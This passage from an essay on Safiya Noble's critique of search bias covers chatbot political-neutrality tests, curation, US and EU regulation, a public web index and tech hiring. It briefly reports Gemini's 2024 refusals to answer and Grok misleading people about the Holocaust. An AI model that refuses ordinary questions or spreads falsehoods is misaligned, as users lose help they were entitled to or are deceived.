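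In November 2025, Anthropic published results from 1,350 such pairs. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated both sides alike in 94% of them, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. OpenAI had released its own test a month earlier and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Both companies were grading their own products, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

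The tests are useful because they can catch a difference that no single answer reveals. But a score of 94% doesn't show whether the remaining 6% all favoured one party or split evenly. Grok's high score seems hard to reconcile with Hickok's examples. The versions may have differed, but even a single version could write equally good essays about taxes for both parties and still mislead people about the Holocaust.

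Someone also has to decide which questions deserve two sides. Pairing an essay arguing that the Holocaust happened with one arguing that it didn't would reward a model for treating the false claim as well as the true one. Choosing the pairs therefore requires much of the political judgment that the test is supposed to measure.

In a 2025 paper, Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and her colleagues argued that full political neutrality is impossible for AI but that developers can approximate it. A model can present several reasonable views, disclose its slant or decline to answer, and people can choose among models with different outlooks. Approximation seems a better standard than perfection, although each method has drawbacks. Gemini's refusals in 2024 show that declining to answer can look like taking a side, and a choice of models doesn't help people who use only the default.

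### Curators and colours

Noble's remedies go well beyond tuning the algorithm. In her first chapter, she criticises Google for leaving results to its algorithm unless the law requires a change, instead of having people keep slurs and degrading images off the first page. Her example in The Root is MartinLutherKing.org, a site that the white supremacists of Stormfront ran to discredit King. It reached the first page of results, and Google would not demote it despite protests. When a racist image of Michelle Obama appeared in 2009, Google ran a disclaimer, which didn't burden users but left the image where it was in the results.

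Google has adopted part of this remedy, with staff who check autocomplete and paid raters, but it says it doesn't use people to arrange web results. One practical reason is the number of new queries. Google has long said that about 15% of each day's queries are ones it has never seen before. Curators could have dealt with "black girls" or the King site quickly, but they could not review all the rare phrases where data voids occur.

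Curators would also need a standard, and the Library of Congress headings show that trained professionals can write demeaning labels. Noble's more original suggestion, which no major search engine uses, would avoid some of this problem. She imagines a results page with pornography in one colour, business in another and entertainment in a third, so that people could see what kinds of page exist and choose among them. Somebody would still have to decide whether a page was pornography or sex education, but a searcher could see that decision and disregard it.

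### Regulation in America and Europe

Noble asks the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to "regulate decency" online, but the First Amendment makes that very difficult. After the Search King ruling, a federal judge in New York held in 2014 that the First Amendment also protected the Chinese search engine Baidu, which pro-democracy writers had accused of leaving their work out of its American results. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that selecting and arranging other people's speech can be expression, and that the government may not interfere just to achieve a balance it prefers.

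The Court left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave, without applying any standards of the company's own. This makes the mirror defence legally awkward, because the more a search company insists that its ranking merely reflects users, the weaker its claim that the ranking is its own speech.

Requiring companies to publish facts about their systems has a better chance. Mucher and colleagues argue that a public body that made AI companies meet racial targets could be compelling their speech, but that American courts have been more tolerant of mandatory factual disclosures. They think audits for public purchasing are probably permitted, although no court has ruled on their method.

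Goldman objected to regulation in general on the grounds that a regulator brings its own view of what people ought to see, and this objection also applies to Noble's proposal. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies Noble would have put in charge, opened an inquiry into whether technology companies were suppressing users' opinions. The power to remove racist material could pass to officials who object to its removal.

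The European Union has tried to regulate without prescribing results. Its Digital Services Act covers search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission designated Google Search and Bing as such in April 2023. Each year, their providers must assess the risks the services pose, including risks to fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

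This fits Noble's concerns better than an American decency rule would, because it requires a company to look for harm before facing public embarrassment. It also lets the company choose the target and write the first account of its own performance. The companies published their first assessments in late 2024. The first fine under the act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not how rankings portray people.

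A rule that took effect in October 2025 lets approved researchers request data that companies don't publish, and it may be the most valuable provision for this subject. The data could show how long bad results for a query stayed up and who saw them. Ryan Burns complained that readers of Noble's book never see an algorithm, and the rule is the closest outsiders have come to a legal right to examine one.

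### A public index

Noble also wants publicly funded search, free of advertising. The closest thing to it is the Open Web Index, which 14 European research institutions and computing centres began building in September 2022 with €8.5 million from the EU. They opened a pilot version in June 2025.

The project crawls web pages and stores them in an index, so that others can build search engines without paying Google or Microsoft for access. A library could build one for children and a university one for historians, each with its own ranking. This is probably the most promising answer to the problem of taking sides, because with several openly different rankings, people don't all have to agree on one target.

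A public engine would struggle to match Google's scale. In 2021 alone, Google spent more than 2,000 times the project's EU grant to be the default search engine on other companies' devices and browsers. A public engine would also start with few users and therefore little click data, which would keep the majority's preferences from shaping its results but make it worse at rare queries. Public ownership would remove only the commercial motive. An engine built on the Open Web Index would find the same pornographic pages for "black girls" that Google found, and its engineers would still have to decide what to do about them.

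### Who gets hired

Technology companies have often answered complaints like Noble's by promising to hire more women and Black engineers. Noble doubts this will be enough, because it leaves the business model unchanged and makes new employees responsible for problems they didn't create. She also wants companies to hire people who have studied the history of race and gender.

The gorilla case suggests that Noble undervalues ordinary hiring a little. If more Black employees had tried Google Photos before its launch, one of them might well have found the fault that Alciné found afterwards. But employees also need the power to act on what they find. Timnit Gebru held a senior job in AI ethics at Google when the company pushed her out over a paper about language models.

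Black people made up about 2% of Google's American workforce in 2014 and 5.7% in 2024. Google's search results for "black girls" had improved before that rise began, and Gemini produced its historically inaccurate images near the end of it. The company's hiring record therefore offers little support for the idea that representation alone determines what its products show. In February 2025, Google dropped its targets for hiring from underrepresented groups.
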